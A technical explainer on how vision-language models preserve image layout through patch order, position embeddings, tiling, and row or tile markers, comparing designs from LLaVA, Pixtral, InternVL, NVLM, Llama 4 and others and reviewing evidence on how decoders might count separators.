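# Row separators and tile markers as sources of image layout in vision-language models

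## How does an image reach a language decoder, and where can its layout be stored?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. Most current models join two networks that were developed separately. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A language decoder, the kind of network behind text chatbots, reads those vectors and the text as one sequence and writes the answer piece by piece. Each item in the sequence is called a token. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is a vector that stands for a small square of the picture. The sequence has an order but no rows or columns, so the model needs some way to preserve the picture's layout in order to answer questions like "is the cup to the left of the plate?" from the image.

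### From pixels to a line of tokens

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model simple enough to follow from end to end. It pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Its encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), a design from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A ViT cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses patches 14 pixels wide, so the image becomes a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches.

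A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. The encoder's layers then mix information between patches by attention, and any patch can receive information from any other. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The dot product of one token's query with a second token's key sets how much of the second token's value is added to the first.

The encoder's output vectors pass through a projector, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a small two-layer network. The original LLaVA used a single matrix to give the vectors the same dimensionality as the decoder's word embeddings (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The projected vectors are called visual tokens, and the decoder handles them like words. *LearnPrunerV2* (2026) describes the usual input as the system prompt, then the visual tokens, then the user's text.

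The 576 vectors enter the decoder row by row. In a grid W patches wide, the patch at row r and column c gets the index i = rW + c, counting from zero (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Grounding Isn't Knowing*).

```
row 0:     0    1    2  ...   23
row 1:    24   25   26  ...   47
row 2:    48   49   50  ...   71
...
row 23:  552  553  554  ...  575
```

LLaVA-1.5 always divides an image into 24 rows of 24 patches, which gives 576 tokens. If the patches are numbered row by row from 0, patch 30 has patch 31 to its right and patch 54 directly below it. Patches 47 and 48 are adjacent in the sequence but lie at opposite edges of the image. The sequence length doesn't determine the grid's shape, since 576 tokens could also form 18 rows of 32 or 16 rows of 36. Because the width is always 24, LLaVA-1.5 can learn it during training and store it in its weights, but a model that accepts images of many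 shapes has no fixed width to learn.

### Position codes in the encoder

Attention by itself ignores position, so an encoder needs a position code. Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a learned vector to each patch, one for each index. The design did not encode two dimensions, but after training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, and so did patches in the same row or column. Position vectors designed for two dimensions brought no significant gain. An encoder can learn the layout from these indices because each index in a fixed grid always refers to the same place. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* plots LLaVA-1.5's position vectors, and the rows and columns separate clearly in the plot.

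Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), introduced in *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position, without adding anything to the token itself. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the attention score becomes qᵀR(n − m)k, where R is the rotation, so position affects the score only through the offset n − m.

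The pairs turn at different speeds. *LongEmbed* (2024) gives the standard choice, θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d) radians per position for pair j of a vector with d numbers. With d = 4 there are two pairs, with speeds 1 and 0.01. Patches 30 and 31 are one position apart, so their relative angles are 1 and 0.01 radians. Patch 30 and the patch below it are 24 positions apart, so their relative angles are 24 radians (three full turns and 5.15 radians) and 0.24 radians. Patches 47 and 48 are on different rows, but their relative angles are also 1 and 0.01 radians, so one-dimensional RoPE does not distinguish them from neighbours in the same row.

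Two-dimensional RoPE fixes this by splitting the vector in half and rotating one half by the column number and the other by the row number (*Reading Images Like Texts*, 2025). Patches 30 and 31 are then one column and no rows apart, while 47 and 48 are 23 columns and one row apart. In *Qwen2-VL*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned vectors in their encoder with two-dimensional RoPE so that the model could take images of any resolution in one pass.

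### Position ids and the causal mask in the decoder

The decoder has its own position system, which assigns decoder position ids to its tokens. In the simplest scheme, these are consecutive numbers across both text and image tokens, used with one-dimensional RoPE. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists this among the schemes now in use, along with schemes whose ids increase more slowly across visual tokens, schemes that give each token several ids, and tokens that mark the end of a row.

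Qwen2-VL gives each token three ids, for time, height and width, and each id sets the rotation for its own share of the dimension pairs. Wang and colleagues call this multimodal RoPE (MRoPE). A text token gets the same number for all three ids, so the scheme is equivalent to ordinary RoPE on text. All tokens of one image share a time id, while their height and width ids follow the grid. Suppose five text tokens with ids 0 to 4 come before an image of 24 × 24 visual tokens. The token at row r and column c gets (5, 5 + r, 5 + c), so the highest id is 28 and the text resumes at 29, rather than at 581 as it would with consecutive numbering.

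Under MRoPE, the offset between two visual tokens is their true offset in rows and columns. How much this offset changes the rotation angles depends on which rotary pairs encode each axis. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that the width ids in Qwen2.5-VL drive the slowest pairs, so a change of column alters the angles only slightly. Words have no row or column, but their ids still place them nearer to some patches than to others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* that a single assignment of ids can give a word the same rotary relation to every patch only if it removes all rotation between the patches.

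A token's position id is separate from its place in the input order. Nearly all language decoders apply a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The top-left patch of an image therefore can't attend to any other patch, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all of them. The question comes last, so its tokens can attend to the entire image. This asymmetry would remain even if every visual token had the same id. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) reports that letting visual tokens attend to later tokens can improve reasoning.

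### Why models cut images into tiles

Fixed-size encoders lose detail. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, trained on image-caption pairs, was not available above 336 pixels, and a page of small print shrunk to that size is unreadable. A larger image gives the encoder more patches than its table has position vectors. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stretched the table by interpolation, but according to the LLaVA-1.5 paper, this usually requires fine-tuning on a large set of image-text pairs and still leaves the model with one fixed size. The paper's alternative was to divide the image into tiles, which are pieces of the size the encoder already handles, and encode each one independently.

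Tiling also makes the number of tokens depend on the image's dimensions. *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of Nvidia models, gives the arithmetic for a 224-pixel encoder that makes 256 tokens per tile. An image of 896 × 672 pixels becomes 4 × 3 = 12 tiles and 3,072 tokens, while one of 448 × 224 needs only 512 tokens.

Real images rarely divide so neatly, so the model first has to pick a grid. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, state the rule for InternVL 2.5, whose tiles measure 448 × 448 pixels:

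1. Compute the aspect ratio r, width divided by height.
2. List every grid of i columns and j rows whose number of tiles, i × j, lies within a set range.
3. Choose the grid whose ratio i/j is closest to r. If several tie, prefer one whose area is at most twice that of the original image.
4. Resize the image to 448i × 448j pixels and cut it.
5. If there is more than one tile, shrink the whole image to 448 × 448 and append it as a thumbnail.

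A photograph of 1600 × 1000 pixels has an aspect ratio r of 1.6. With a limit of six tiles, the closest candidate grid is 3 × 2, which has a ratio of 1.5. The image is resized to 1344 × 896 pixels, which narrows it slightly, and split into six tiles. The encoder makes 1,024 vectors per tile, and a merging step joins each block of four, leaving 256 visual tokens per tile. The six tiles and a thumbnail, at 256 tokens each, total 1,792 visual tokens.

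This rule depends more on an image's shape than its size. In an example from *InternVL-X* (2025), an 80 × 20 pixel image gets four tiles in a 4:1 grid, while a 345 × 372 image stays whole. InternVL stretches images to fit the grid, but other models pad them. In the pipeline *ID-Align* (2025) describes, the enlarged image often keeps its proportions and blank space fills the rest of the grid. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, can produce up to five separately encoded groups of 576 tokens, or 2,880 in total, in the configuration described in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

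The thumbnail gives the decoder one view that the encoder produced from the whole scene. The LLaVA-1.5 paper adds it to provide global context and to reduce artifacts from splitting and merging.

The encoder processes each tile as if it were a complete image, so its position code restarts with each tile. The top-left patches of the first and sixth tiles get the same position vector, and two tiles with identical pixels produce identical lists of vectors wherever they lie in the image. The encoder's position code therefore records a patch's place within its tile but not the tile's place in the image. In the 3 × 2 example, a patch coded as "far left" may lie at the left edge of the photograph, a third of the way across, or two thirds of the way across.

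The token order also changes if the model lists its tiles one after another. Each InternVL tile is a grid of 16 × 16 visual tokens, so the last token in the top row of the first tile has index 15. The token next to it across the border is the first token of the second tile, which has index 256. LLaVA-1.5's high-resolution variant instead joins the tiles into one large map before passing them to the decoder.

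### Four places for layout

By the time the decoder starts work, layout can be in four places:

- **The content of the visual tokens.** The encoder position code leaves traces in the vectors that the encoder puts out. The pixels contribute too, since sky tends to be at the top and a face in profile points one way.
- **The decoder position ids**, whether one running number or separate ids for height and width.
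- **Token order**, which acts through the causal mask whatever the ids are.
- **Inserted markers.** A row separator is a token placed after each row of visual tokens, and a tile tag is a token or short string that marks a tile's start, number or position.

Models fill these places differently.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL 2.5 with several tiles | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder position code | learned vectors, whole image | learned vectors, restarted in each tile | two-dimensional RoPE, whole image |
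| Decoder position ids | one running number | one running number | time, height and width |
| Token order | row by row | tile by tile, row by row within each | row by row |
| Markers | none | start and end of the image only | start and end of the image only |

Nothing in the middle column explicitly gives a tile's position, so a decoder has to infer it from the order of the tiles, the thumbnail or what the tiles show.

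### Finding out which place a decoder uses

A model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers, and the main research methods differ in whether they can detect this. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors (reviewed in Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A probe for layout might take the vector of one visual token at some layer of the decoder and predict its column, where guessing among 24 columns would be right about 4% of the time. High accuracy shows that the column can be recovered from the vector, but not that the decoder uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models that encoded properties their task did not need, and probes that beat chance even on a property distributed as random noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns of "leftover" information that later computation never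 uses.

Interventions edit the input or the internal state and check whether the answer changes. The simplest is ablation, which removes a part or overwrites it with something neutral. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* replaced the visual tokens covering one object with an average visual vector. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, while accuracy on its spatial relation to a second object fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the same number of random tokens barely affected the boxes, so the drop came from losing the object's tokens.

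Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on one input and saving its internal activations, then running it on a second input that differs in one respect and overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. If the two inputs are a photograph and its mirror image, left and right are swapped but most of the content stays the same.

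Copying activations between two runs tests different things depending on the direction of the copy. Suppose the original photograph is the clean input and its mirror image is the corrupted one. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a signal is necessary, because the correct answer breaks if the model needed what was replaced. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the signal is sufficient to restore the original answer on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a decoder needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not recover the answer, even though A is necessary. Corrupting A alone does not break the answer if either signal is enough, even though A is sufficient.

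A decoder might be able to get a patch's column from either row separators or position ids. If so, removing the separators would leave its answers unchanged, but that would not prove that it never reads them. Similar backup occurs in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which researchers disabled one component and others compensated for about 70% of its effect.

Position codes are especially easy to change in isolation. Cui and colleagues leave every pixel in place and replace each patch's column number w with W − 1 − w, where W is the number of columns. They then compare the model's answer with the one it gives for a truly mirrored image, and measure sufficiency as the share of questions on which the two answers agree. Because each question has only two options, some of that agreement could come from any disruption to the column numbers, so they also scramble the numbers in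 ways that don't mirror the image.

Markers are harder to isolate because deleting them also changes the position ids of later tokens. If an image has 24 rows of patches with a separator after each, deleting the separators moves the last row 23 places earlier and the question 24 places earlier. Overwriting each separator with a neutral vector avoids this shift but gives the decoder an input unlike anything in its training.

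## Which row and tile markers do models insert?

The simplest marker is a row separator, and Fuyu-8B is an early model that used one. Adept AI released it on 17 October 2023, according to Hugging Face's *Fuyu* page. Fuyu has no vision encoder. A linear projection turns each patch of pixels into a vector for the decoder, and the patches enter row by row. Adept AI's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* explains that the company removed the position embeddings specific to images and added a "special image-newline character" to mark the end of each row. According to the card, this lets the decoder reuse its position system for text, so Adept AI could train it on images of any size.

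Fuyu has no encoder to supply a position code, so its decoder can get layout only from the pixels, the running position numbers, the token order and the newlines.

A marker can indicate a boundary, give an address, or do both. Fuyu inserts the same newline token after every row, so the token marks a boundary but doesn't give the row number. A tag that reads "row 1, column 2" gives an address. Markers also differ in where their vectors come from. Ordinary text, such as a comma, already has a vector from the decoder's text training, while vectors for new tokens have to be learned during training on images.

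### Row separators in untiled models

*Pixtral 12B* (2024) describes a model from Mistral AI that places a break token between rows and an end token after the last row. The stated purpose is to help the model distinguish images with the same number of patches but different shapes. Pixtral's patches are 16 × 16 pixels, so an image of 512 × 512 pixels gives 32 rows of 32 patches, and one that is 1,024 pixels wide and 256 high gives 16 rows of 64. Both have 1,024 patches, but the first has 31 break tokens and the second has 15.

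Pixtral uses these tokens even though its encoder processes each image whole, at its original resolution and aspect ratio, and applies two-dimensional RoPE. The decoder treats image tokens the same way as text tokens and applies one-dimensional RoPE to both, so its position ids don't encode rows or columns. The break tokens are the only explicit sign of the image's width.

Some image generators use the same format. In *Intern Lumina U2*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a diffusion language model that both reads and generates images, filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing strictly from left to right. A separate tokenizer network first reduces each patch of 16 × 16 pixels to eight codes, each an index into its own table of 4,096 entries. The main network has a matching table of learned vectors for each code, with extra entries for markers. Entry 5001 in all eight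 tables marks the end of an image row.

An image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a grid of 16 × 16 positions. One delimiter per row brings the total to 16 × 17 = 272. At 1024 × 1024 pixels the total is 64 × 65 = 4,160, so the delimiters' share of the sequence falls from about 6% to 1.5%. The tokenizer has a four-dimensional rotary position code of its own, but the main network receives only consecutive position ids, and each delimiter uses up one of them. Yu and colleagues print an example with a 2 × 2 grid:

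```
id 0      start of image
id 1-2    first row
id 3      row delimiter
id 4-5    second row
id 6      row delimiter
id 7      end of image
```

When the model generates an image, the grid has the same format, but the model's output layer can output only the 4,096 image codes in each table. This implies that the model cannot produce a delimiter and that the software has to lay out the rows in advance.

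Intern Lumina U2 also accepts videos and three-dimensional objects. Videos have one delimiter for the end of a row and another for the end of a frame, while three-dimensional objects have one for rows and one for layers. For both, the sequence leaves out empty positions, and a row gets a delimiter only if it contains something, so the third token after a delimiter might be in the third column or the thirtieth. In an ordinary image every position is present, so a token's distance from the last delimiter gives its column.

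### Two ways to order the tokens of several tiles

When an image is split into tiles, the model's designers must order the tokens before choosing markers. They can list the tiles one after another, with each tile's tokens in row order, or reassemble the tiles into one large grid and flatten it row by row, usually with a separator at the end of each full row.

Suppose two side-by-side tiles each have 16 × 16 visual tokens. The numbers below are the tokens' positions in the sequence, and square brackets enclose row separators.

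```
Tile after tile
            left tile       right tile
row 0:      0 ...  15       256 ... 271
row 1:     16 ...  31       272 ... 287
...
row 15:   240 ... 255       496 ... 511

Reassembled, with row separators
            left tile       right tile
row 0:      0 ...  15        16 ...  31   [32]
row 1:     33 ...  48        49 ...  64   [65]
...
row 15:   495 ... 510       511 ... 526   [527]
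```

Horizontal neighbours across the border are 241 positions apart in every row in the first order (in the top row, for example, 256 − 15) and 1 apart in the reassembled order. For square tiles n tokens wide, the gap in the first order is n² − n + 1, plus the length of any tag between the tiles.

Reassembly increases the distance between vertical neighbours inside a tile. They are 16 positions apart when the model lists tiles one after another and 33 apart in a reassembled grid two tiles wide, or 32 without separators. Across a horizontal border between tiles, reassembly can shorten the distance. In a grid three tiles wide and two high, a token in the bottom row of the first tile is 528 positions from the one directly below it when the model lists tiles one after another, and 49 positions from it in the reassembled grid with separators.

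The order also changes which tokens can attend to each other under a causal mask. If the tiles follow one another, every token in the right tile can attend to all 256 tokens in the left tile. In the reassembled grid, a token in the right tile's top row can attend to only the 16 left-tile tokens in its own row.

In both orders, the encoder position code still restarts at the border.

### Row separators on a reassembled grid

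LLaVA-NeXT uses the reassembled order. Its implementation in vLLM, an open-source library for running language models, stores the row separator as a single learned vector called `image_newline`. The vector is as long as one of the decoder's word embeddings, and the code inserts it after the projector has processed the visual tokens. For an image with several tiles, the code works as follows:

1. Put the thumbnail's tokens first, without row separators.
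2. Arrange the tokens of the other tiles into one grid that matches the picture.
3. Cut off the rows or columns that came from padding.
4. Add a copy of `image_newline` at the end of each remaining row.
5. Flatten the grid row by row and place it after the thumbnail.

Because of step 3, the length of a row depends on the picture's shape as well as the number of tiles. A grid of 2 × 2 tiles with 24 × 24 tokens each has 48 × 48 tokens in all. In this grid, a 4:3 landscape photograph fills 36 rows of 48 tokens, and a 3:4 portrait photograph fills 48 rows of 36. Both have 1,728 visual tokens, but the landscape photograph gets 36 separators and the portrait gets 48. If an image has only one tile, the code adds a single `image_newline` after all of its tokens, so no markers separate its rows.

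Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD*, used the same arrangement for a model that accepts up to 55 tiles per image. They put a learnable newline token at the end of each row of the reassembled grid and a new "separate" token between the thumbnail and the grid. Both tokens were initialized randomly. They added the newline because row length varies from image to image, which could make it hard for the model to determine which tokens belong to the same row. They expected this problem to matter most for documents, charts and tables.

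Row and tile markers vary widely in design. Each tile gives 12 × 12 tokens after merging, so nine tiles give 1,296 tokens whether they form a square (36 rows of 36) or a horizontal strip (12 rows of 108).

In *DeepSeek-VL2*, the separators cover the thumbnail as well. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-VL2*, use tiles of 384 × 384 pixels, each of which becomes 14 × 14 tokens. The thumbnail comes first and has a newline token after each row, which makes 14 × 15 = 210 tokens. A view separator follows, and then the reassembled grid with a newline after each full row. For m rows and n columns of tiles, the length is

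210 + 1 + 14m × (14n + 1).

With two rows of three tiles, this comes to 210 + 1 + 28 × 43 = 1,415 tokens. The "tile newline", as Wu and colleagues call it, is a row separator. Nothing in the sequence marks the border between two tiles in the same row.

### Markers between tiles

Row separators are less useful when tiles follow one another, because every tile usually has the same number of tokens per row. The arrangement of the tiles does vary, and most markers in these models describe it.

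Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-UHD*, mark it with punctuation. A comma separates tiles in the same row, and a newline character separates one row of tiles from the next. Their reason is that the division differs from image to image, so the language model needs information about how the tiles fit together. An image 672 pixels wide and 1008 high becomes three rows of two tiles:

```
tile , tile
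tile , tile
tile , tile
```

The sequence contains three commas and two newlines, which mark the boundaries between tiles. A comma means that the next tile is to the right, and a newline means that it starts the row below, but neither gives the tile's absolute position in the grid.

LLaVA-UHD could not easily use separators inside a tile. Its compression layer uses 64 learned queries to reduce each tile's 576 vectors to 64, and each query can gather information from anywhere in the tile. The 64 resulting vectors therefore don't correspond to patches and have no rows. Dai and colleagues left such a layer out of their cross-attention model partly because this mixing may disrupt the spatial relations between patches.

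Llama 4, a model family from Meta, has a similar pair of markers, but they are dedicated tokens instead of punctuation. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes them as helper tokens for the X and Y axes of the image. The exact order is visible in MaxText, an open-source library that prepares images for Llama 4. For two rows of two tiles, the sequence is:

```
start of image
tile, x separator, tile, y separator
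tile, x separator, tile, y separator
image token, thumbnail
end of image
```

The y separator also follows the last row of tiles, unlike LLaVA-UHD's newline. Both separators have their own vocabulary entries, so their vectors are learned. The image token has the same role as DeepSeek-VL2's view separator, though here the thumbnail comes last.

NVLM's markers say which tile comes next. Dai and colleagues insert a short piece of text before the 256 visual tokens of each tile. They argue that a language model has no prior knowledge of tiling, so a plain run of tokens from several tiles could confuse it. They compared three kinds of text tag:

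- A one-dimensional tag gives the tile's number, from 1 to at most 6.
- A two-dimensional grid tag gives the tile's column and row, starting from x0 and y0.
- A bounding-box tag gives the coordinates of the tile's top-left and bottom-right corners within the whole image.

In the first two schemes, the thumbnail has a tag that identifies it as the global view.

A tile's number gives its position only if the decoder also has the shape of the tile grid. Tile 4 is at the left edge of the second row in a grid three tiles wide and two high, but at the right edge of that row in a grid two wide and three high. The two-dimensional tags remove this ambiguity. Dai and colleagues still chose the one-dimensional tag because it did best overall on their benchmarks, and they hypothesise that it generalises better at test time.

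NVLM-X also uses the tags, but its decoder does not take visual tokens into its main sequence. Instead, it accesses them through cross-attention, extra layers that let text tokens attend to a separate store of image vectors. The numbered tags are in the text, and a mask allows each tag to attend only to the visual tokens of its own tile. Each tag is therefore tied to its tile by the mask rather than by its position in a shared sequence.

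SmolVLM, a family of small models from Hugging Face, tags each image tile with its row and column. In *SmolVLM*, Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues (2025) first wrote each tag as a plain string with the words "row" and "col" and two numbers. They later replaced the strings with learned positional tokens because training of the small models had stalled with the strings. Both forms give the same address, but the decoder has to combine several pieces of text to interpret a string, while a learned token can represent the whole address in one vector.

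### Models without row or tile markers

LLaVA-1.5 avoids varying row lengths by padding every image to a square. Xu and colleagues point out two drawbacks. An image four times as tall as it is wide fills only a quarter of the square, so three quarters of the encoder's work goes to padding. The model also can't tell padding from a real grey area. Xu and colleagues drew coloured rectangles surrounded by the exact grey that LLaVA-1.5 uses for padding, and asked the model for the colour of the leftmost, rightmost, top or bottom area. The model ignored the grey and named the rectangle's colour in 87.1% to 100% of cases, depending on the side and the image's shape.

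InternVL puts nothing between its tiles, and Dai and colleagues use this design as the "no tag" condition in their comparison. Qwen2-VL and its successor Qwen2.5-VL encode rows and columns in their decoder position ids, so they need no markers for them.

*LLaVA-UHD v3* drops the comma and newline markers that the first version introduced. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed these markers because the model now encodes the entire image in one pass at its native resolution, which leaves no tile arrangement to convey to the language model. Only an opening and a closing marker remain around the image.

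| Model | Row or tile marker | Vector or text | What the marker gives | Token order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyu-8B (2023) | after each row | learned vector | boundary | whole image, row by row |
| LLaVA-NeXT (2024) | after each row of the tile grid | learned vector | boundary | reassembled grid |
| InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD (2024) | after each row of the tile grid | learned vector | boundary | reassembled grid |
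| LLaVA-UHD (2024) | comma or newline between tiles | text | boundary and direction | tile after tile |
| NVLM (2024) | tag before each tile | text | tile number; grid position or corners in variants | tile after tile |
| Pixtral 12B (2024) | between rows | learned vector | boundary | whole image, row by row |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (2024) | after each row, thumbnail included | learned vector | boundary | reassembled grid |
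| SmolVLM (2025) | tag for each tile | text, later learned vector | row and column of the tile | tile after tile |
| Llama 4 (2025) | x or y separator after each tile | learned vector | boundary and direction | tile after tile |
| Intern Lumina U2 (2026) | after each row | learned vector | boundary | whole image, row by row |
| LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-UHD v3 | none | – | – | whole image, row by row |
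| InternVL 2.5 | none | – | – | tile after tile |

### Are markers disappearing?

Sun and colleagues describe a growing trend among leading models towards encoding the whole image at native resolution. They write that early models cut images into tiles to save computation, which fragmented the view of the scene. If the trend continues, tile tags should become rarer, because models that encode the image whole have no tiles to tag.

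When a model accepts images at their native proportions, row lengths vary, and *Pixtral 12B* gives this as the reason for its row separators, which it calls break tokens. LLaVA-UHD v3 can produce the same number of visual tokens for a square image and a wide one, but it adds nothing to the sequence to distinguish them. Its decoder presumably has to rely on whatever position information the encoder leaves in the vectors.

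Two releases from 2026 are consistent with this distinction. Intern Lumina U2 doesn't tile its images, but it inserts a delimiter after every row, and its main network has no two-dimensional position ids. The report on ZAYA1-VL-8B still lists end-of-row tokens among the schemes in use. This is a small sample, and both reports come from developers who publish their designs. Dai and colleagues noted in 2024 that the architectures of the leading proprietary models were undisclosed, so the trend that Sun and colleagues describe is easiest to check in open models.

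A model can convey image layout without row separators by using decoder position ids with separate numbers for height and width, as Qwen2.5-VL does, or a fixed image shape, as LLaVA-1.5 does. MaxText's code for Gemma 4, a Google model, sets a single image size of 960 × 672 pixels, which always gives 2,520 patches and 280 visual tokens. In a model with neither substitute, row length varies whether or not the model cuts the image into tiles.

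## How could a decoder compute rows and columns from separators, and has this been observed?

If an image is encoded as 24 visual tokens with no markers, the tokens could form 4 rows of 6 or 6 rows of 4. Counting tokens, rows and columns from 0, token 7 is in row 1, column 1 of the first grid and in row 1, column 3 of the second.

```
4 rows of 6                6 rows of 4
 0   1   2   3   4   5      0   1   2   3
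 6  [7]  8   9  10  11      4   5   6  [7]
12  13  14  15  16  17      8   9  10  11
...                        ...
```

The patch above token 7 is token 1 if rows are six tokens long and token 3 if they are four tokens long, so a decoder that uses the wrong width also gets the vertical neighbours wrong.

With a separator after each row of W patches, the patch in row r and column c is at position r(W + 1) + c. Token 7 is then at position 8 in both grids, since 1 × 7 + 1 = 1 × 5 + 3 = 8. Its position number still doesn't distinguish the grids, but the position of the separator before it does, since that is 6 in the first grid and 4 in the second.

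### Finding the column, the row and the width

A decoder could compute the column from the distance to the most recent separator. All row separators enter the decoder as the same vector, so one query can match all of them. Rotary position embedding then lets an attention head favour the nearest. The column is the distance minus one, which gives 8 − 6 − 1 = 1 in the first grid and 8 − 4 − 1 = 3 in the second. The top row has no separator before it, so the decoder can use a start-of-image marker instead.

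A decoder could work out a patch's column from the share of attention the patch gives to the latest separator. Attending to the separator isn't enough by itself, because a head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the separator's value vector doesn't include its distance from the patch. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens from the latest separator to the current patch. A patch in column c then attends to c + 2 tokens, so the separator's share is 1/(c + 2). The share is 1/2 in column 0, 1/3 in column 1 and 1/4 in column 2, and later layers can convert it into a column number. It would be hard for a single head to cut off its attention exactly at the separator, but several heads with different ranges could approximate this.

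The row number requires a count of the earlier separators, but attention averages over tokens, so a head that attends only to identical separators gives the same output after two of them as after twenty. To count them, the head must also attend to a different token, such as the start-of-image marker. If it attends equally to that marker and to r earlier separators, the marker receives 1/(r + 1) of the attention. Each separator can compute this count once, and the patches in the next row can copy the result by attending to that separator.

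A head can find the width by attending evenly to all the image tokens in complete rows. One token in every W + 1 is a separator, so the separators' share is 1/7 in the first grid and 1/5 in the second. This fails when a row is incomplete. At token 7, for example, both grids have had one separator in nine tokens, so the share is 1/9 in both. The question's tokens come after the whole image, so they can get the exact share. A patch in the top row cannot get the width, because the causal mask hides all later tokens.

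The shares also get closer together as images get larger. Widths of 6 and 7 give 0.143 and 0.125, while widths of 64 and 65 differ by only about 0.0002. More robustly, each separator can measure its distance from the previous separator, which is W + 1, using the same heads that find the columns.

Once patches hold their row and column numbers, a head in a later layer can find vertical neighbours by matching columns. A head that always attends a fixed number of positions back can do this for only one image width.

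### What is known about counting in transformers

Work on counting supports parts of this scheme. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal counter that updates with each item in a list. The count is stored mainly in the final token or region and can be transferred to another context. Models also used separators in text as shortcuts for tracking the number of items, and the separators strongly influenced counting accuracy. Vision-language models followed the same general pattern when counting objects in a picture, but the separators the paper describes were in text.

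Transformers don't count reliably in general. In their supplement, Hasani and colleagues cite Fu and others, who found systematic failures when models counted letters, and Zhang and others, who argue that transformers have no inherent mechanism for unbounded counting. Counting rows is easier because the number of rows is limited. Pixtral, for example, turns an image 1,024 pixels high into 64 rows. Separators also mark the row boundaries explicitly, whereas tokens don't mark the individual letters in a word.

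Counting separators doesn't require position ids. *NVIDIA Nemotron-Parse 1.1* (2025) describes a document-reading model whose decoder has no position embeddings, yet its accuracy is comparable to that of versions with them. The paper's explanation is that the network can infer a token's place in the sequence from the causal mask. Editing the position ids in an experiment on separators therefore leaves this second source of position information intact.

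### A language model that counts from line breaks

The closest observation of the column algorithm comes from text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text wrapped at a fixed width. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability. This requires tracking the number of characters since the last newline. For the first few tokens of a line, several attention heads in the first layer attend only to that newline, and then their attention spreads over the recent tokens. Each head makes this switch at a different distance, so together they give a finer count than any single head. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers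 raised this to 0.97. Each newline token holds the width of the line it ends, and heads in later layers compare this width with the current count to detect an approaching line end. Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses the count. Removing the six dimensions that hold it made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline, and substituting the average activations for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

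This is nearly the scheme described above, with characters in place of patches. Claude's heads have to correct for the varying lengths of text tokens, which is unnecessary for images because every visual token is exactly one column wide.

The comparison is weaker for training. A language model has to predict newlines, so training rewards an accurate count. A vision-language model that doesn't generate images gets its separators as input. In Yu and colleagues' training example for image understanding with Intern Lumina U2, only masked positions in the text answer contribute to the loss. Training can therefore encourage such a model to count columns only indirectly, through questions whose answers depend on layout.

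A decoder might also inherit the skill from the trained language model that most vision-language models start from. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the line-wrapping setup with open models and finds internal features that respond most strongly at particular positions in the line, so the ability isn't unique to Claude. It is less clear whether an inherited newline head would respond to a row separator. LLaVA-NeXT's `image_newline` is a new learned vector and need not resemble the newline of ordinary text. But Claude's heads respond to more than newlines. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes, into an ordinary sentence. Heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to the "@@", and this disrupted the prediction of the line break. They tried 180 two-character strings and found that most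 had only a moderate effect. Most of the few that caused substantial disruption looked like code or delimiters.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The model's predictions become accurate when a representation of the character count emerges. Removing the dimensions associated with the count has no effect early in training, before that representation has formed, but increasingly suppresses line breaks as the representation develops.

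### End-of-row tokens in grid puzzles

Grid puzzles allow controlled comparisons because a researcher can train small models from scratch with and without each component. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one small coloured grid into another. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate three-layer model for each puzzle on one million generated examples. Each cell was one token, and the model had to generate the entire output grid.

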